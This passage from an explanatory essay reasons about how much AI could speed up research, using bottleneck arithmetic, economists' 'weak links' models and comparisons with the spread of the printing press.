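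The study also asked its respondents what might prevent such speeds. Even one small obstacle can greatly reduce the speed-up. Suppose that cells need five of the 30 weeks to grow, and that this growth can't be accelerated. The project then takes 6.7 weeks, so the speed-up drops from 53 times to 15. AI could still reduce this delay by predicting the result well enough to make the experiment unnecessary, or by choosing experiments so well that the team needs fewer of them.

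*The Novelty Bottleneck* instead places the limit in the new decisions that people have to make themselves, where extra AI agents do not help. It would be risky to assume that the share of work requiring such decisions is fixed, because a Claude model found the core of a major result with no human input.

The formula describes the time for one project, but a field's output also depends on how many projects run at once. *The Novelty Bottleneck* mentions John Gustafson's counterpoint that people often use extra computing power to do more work in the same time. If a laboratory had the money for ten times as many benches and enough AI to do the desk work for all of them, it could run ten of the 37-week projects side by side. It would finish 27 times as many projects as before in the same time, although each would be only 2.7 times as fast. Running projects side by side helps most when they are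 independent, as in testing a thousand possible drugs, and less when each experiment depends on the result of the last.

Economists apply similar reasoning to the whole economy and call the slow tasks "weak links". In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) notes that a computer can do a huge calculation almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which calculation is worth doing. He argues that growth will speed up greatly only when machines can do the vast majority of such tasks. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model this effect. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites the model's projections that AI would make output 4 percent higher by 2040 and that explosive growth might become detectable only some time after 2100. He notes that AI researchers and executives expect large effects within decades or even years.

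Most of this disagreement is about how soon *f* will approach 1, which can't be calculated from the formula. Jones and Tonetti base their model on American data since the 1950s, a period in which machines took over tasks one at a time and people did the rest. That history will be a poor guide if AI learns to do the remaining tasks too, but it may be a rather good one if some of them depend on growing cells, building power stations or getting permission.

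### Dividing every delay by the same number

A tempting shortcut is to divide all of print's other delays by how much faster AI has spread. The press took about fifty years, until 1500, to reach 205 cities, and AI took about three, until 2025, to reach most researchers, so AI spread about 17 times as fast. Newton's *Principia* appeared 187 years after 1500, so AI's equivalent would be due 11 years after 2025, in 2036.

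The forecast depends on what counts as spreading. ChatGPT reached users around the world in about five days. If that counts, AI spread about 3,650 times as fast as the press, and its equivalent of Newton's *Principia* should have appeared about 19 days later.

Fink and colleagues' results cast doubt on another of the shortcut's assumptions, that whatever sped up adoption sped up everything else equally. They found that technologies invented a century later reached countries with lags about 67 percent shorter, but how intensively countries used them, compared with the richest economies, rose by only 12 percent. Adoption itself has also sped up unevenly. They estimate that solar power, invented in 1954, had an average lag of 56 years, longer than the telegraph's.

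Suppose that 70 years of a 100-year delay came from copying, travelling and searching for books, and 30 from waiting for the planets to move. If AI handles information 17 times as fast, dividing the whole delay by 17 gives a forecast of about 6 years. Dividing only the 70 years gives about 4, but the planets still take 30, so the forecast is about 34 years, almost six times as long.

A forecast of pace has to specify a field and an outcome. For a theorem that a proof checker can confirm, AI may already be able to speed up almost all of the work, so the delays seen with print are nearly irrelevant. If a drug takes three years to design and seven to test on patients, an AI that designed it overnight would make the whole process only about 1.4 times as fast. To speed it up further, AI would have to shorten the trials or make fewer of them fail.
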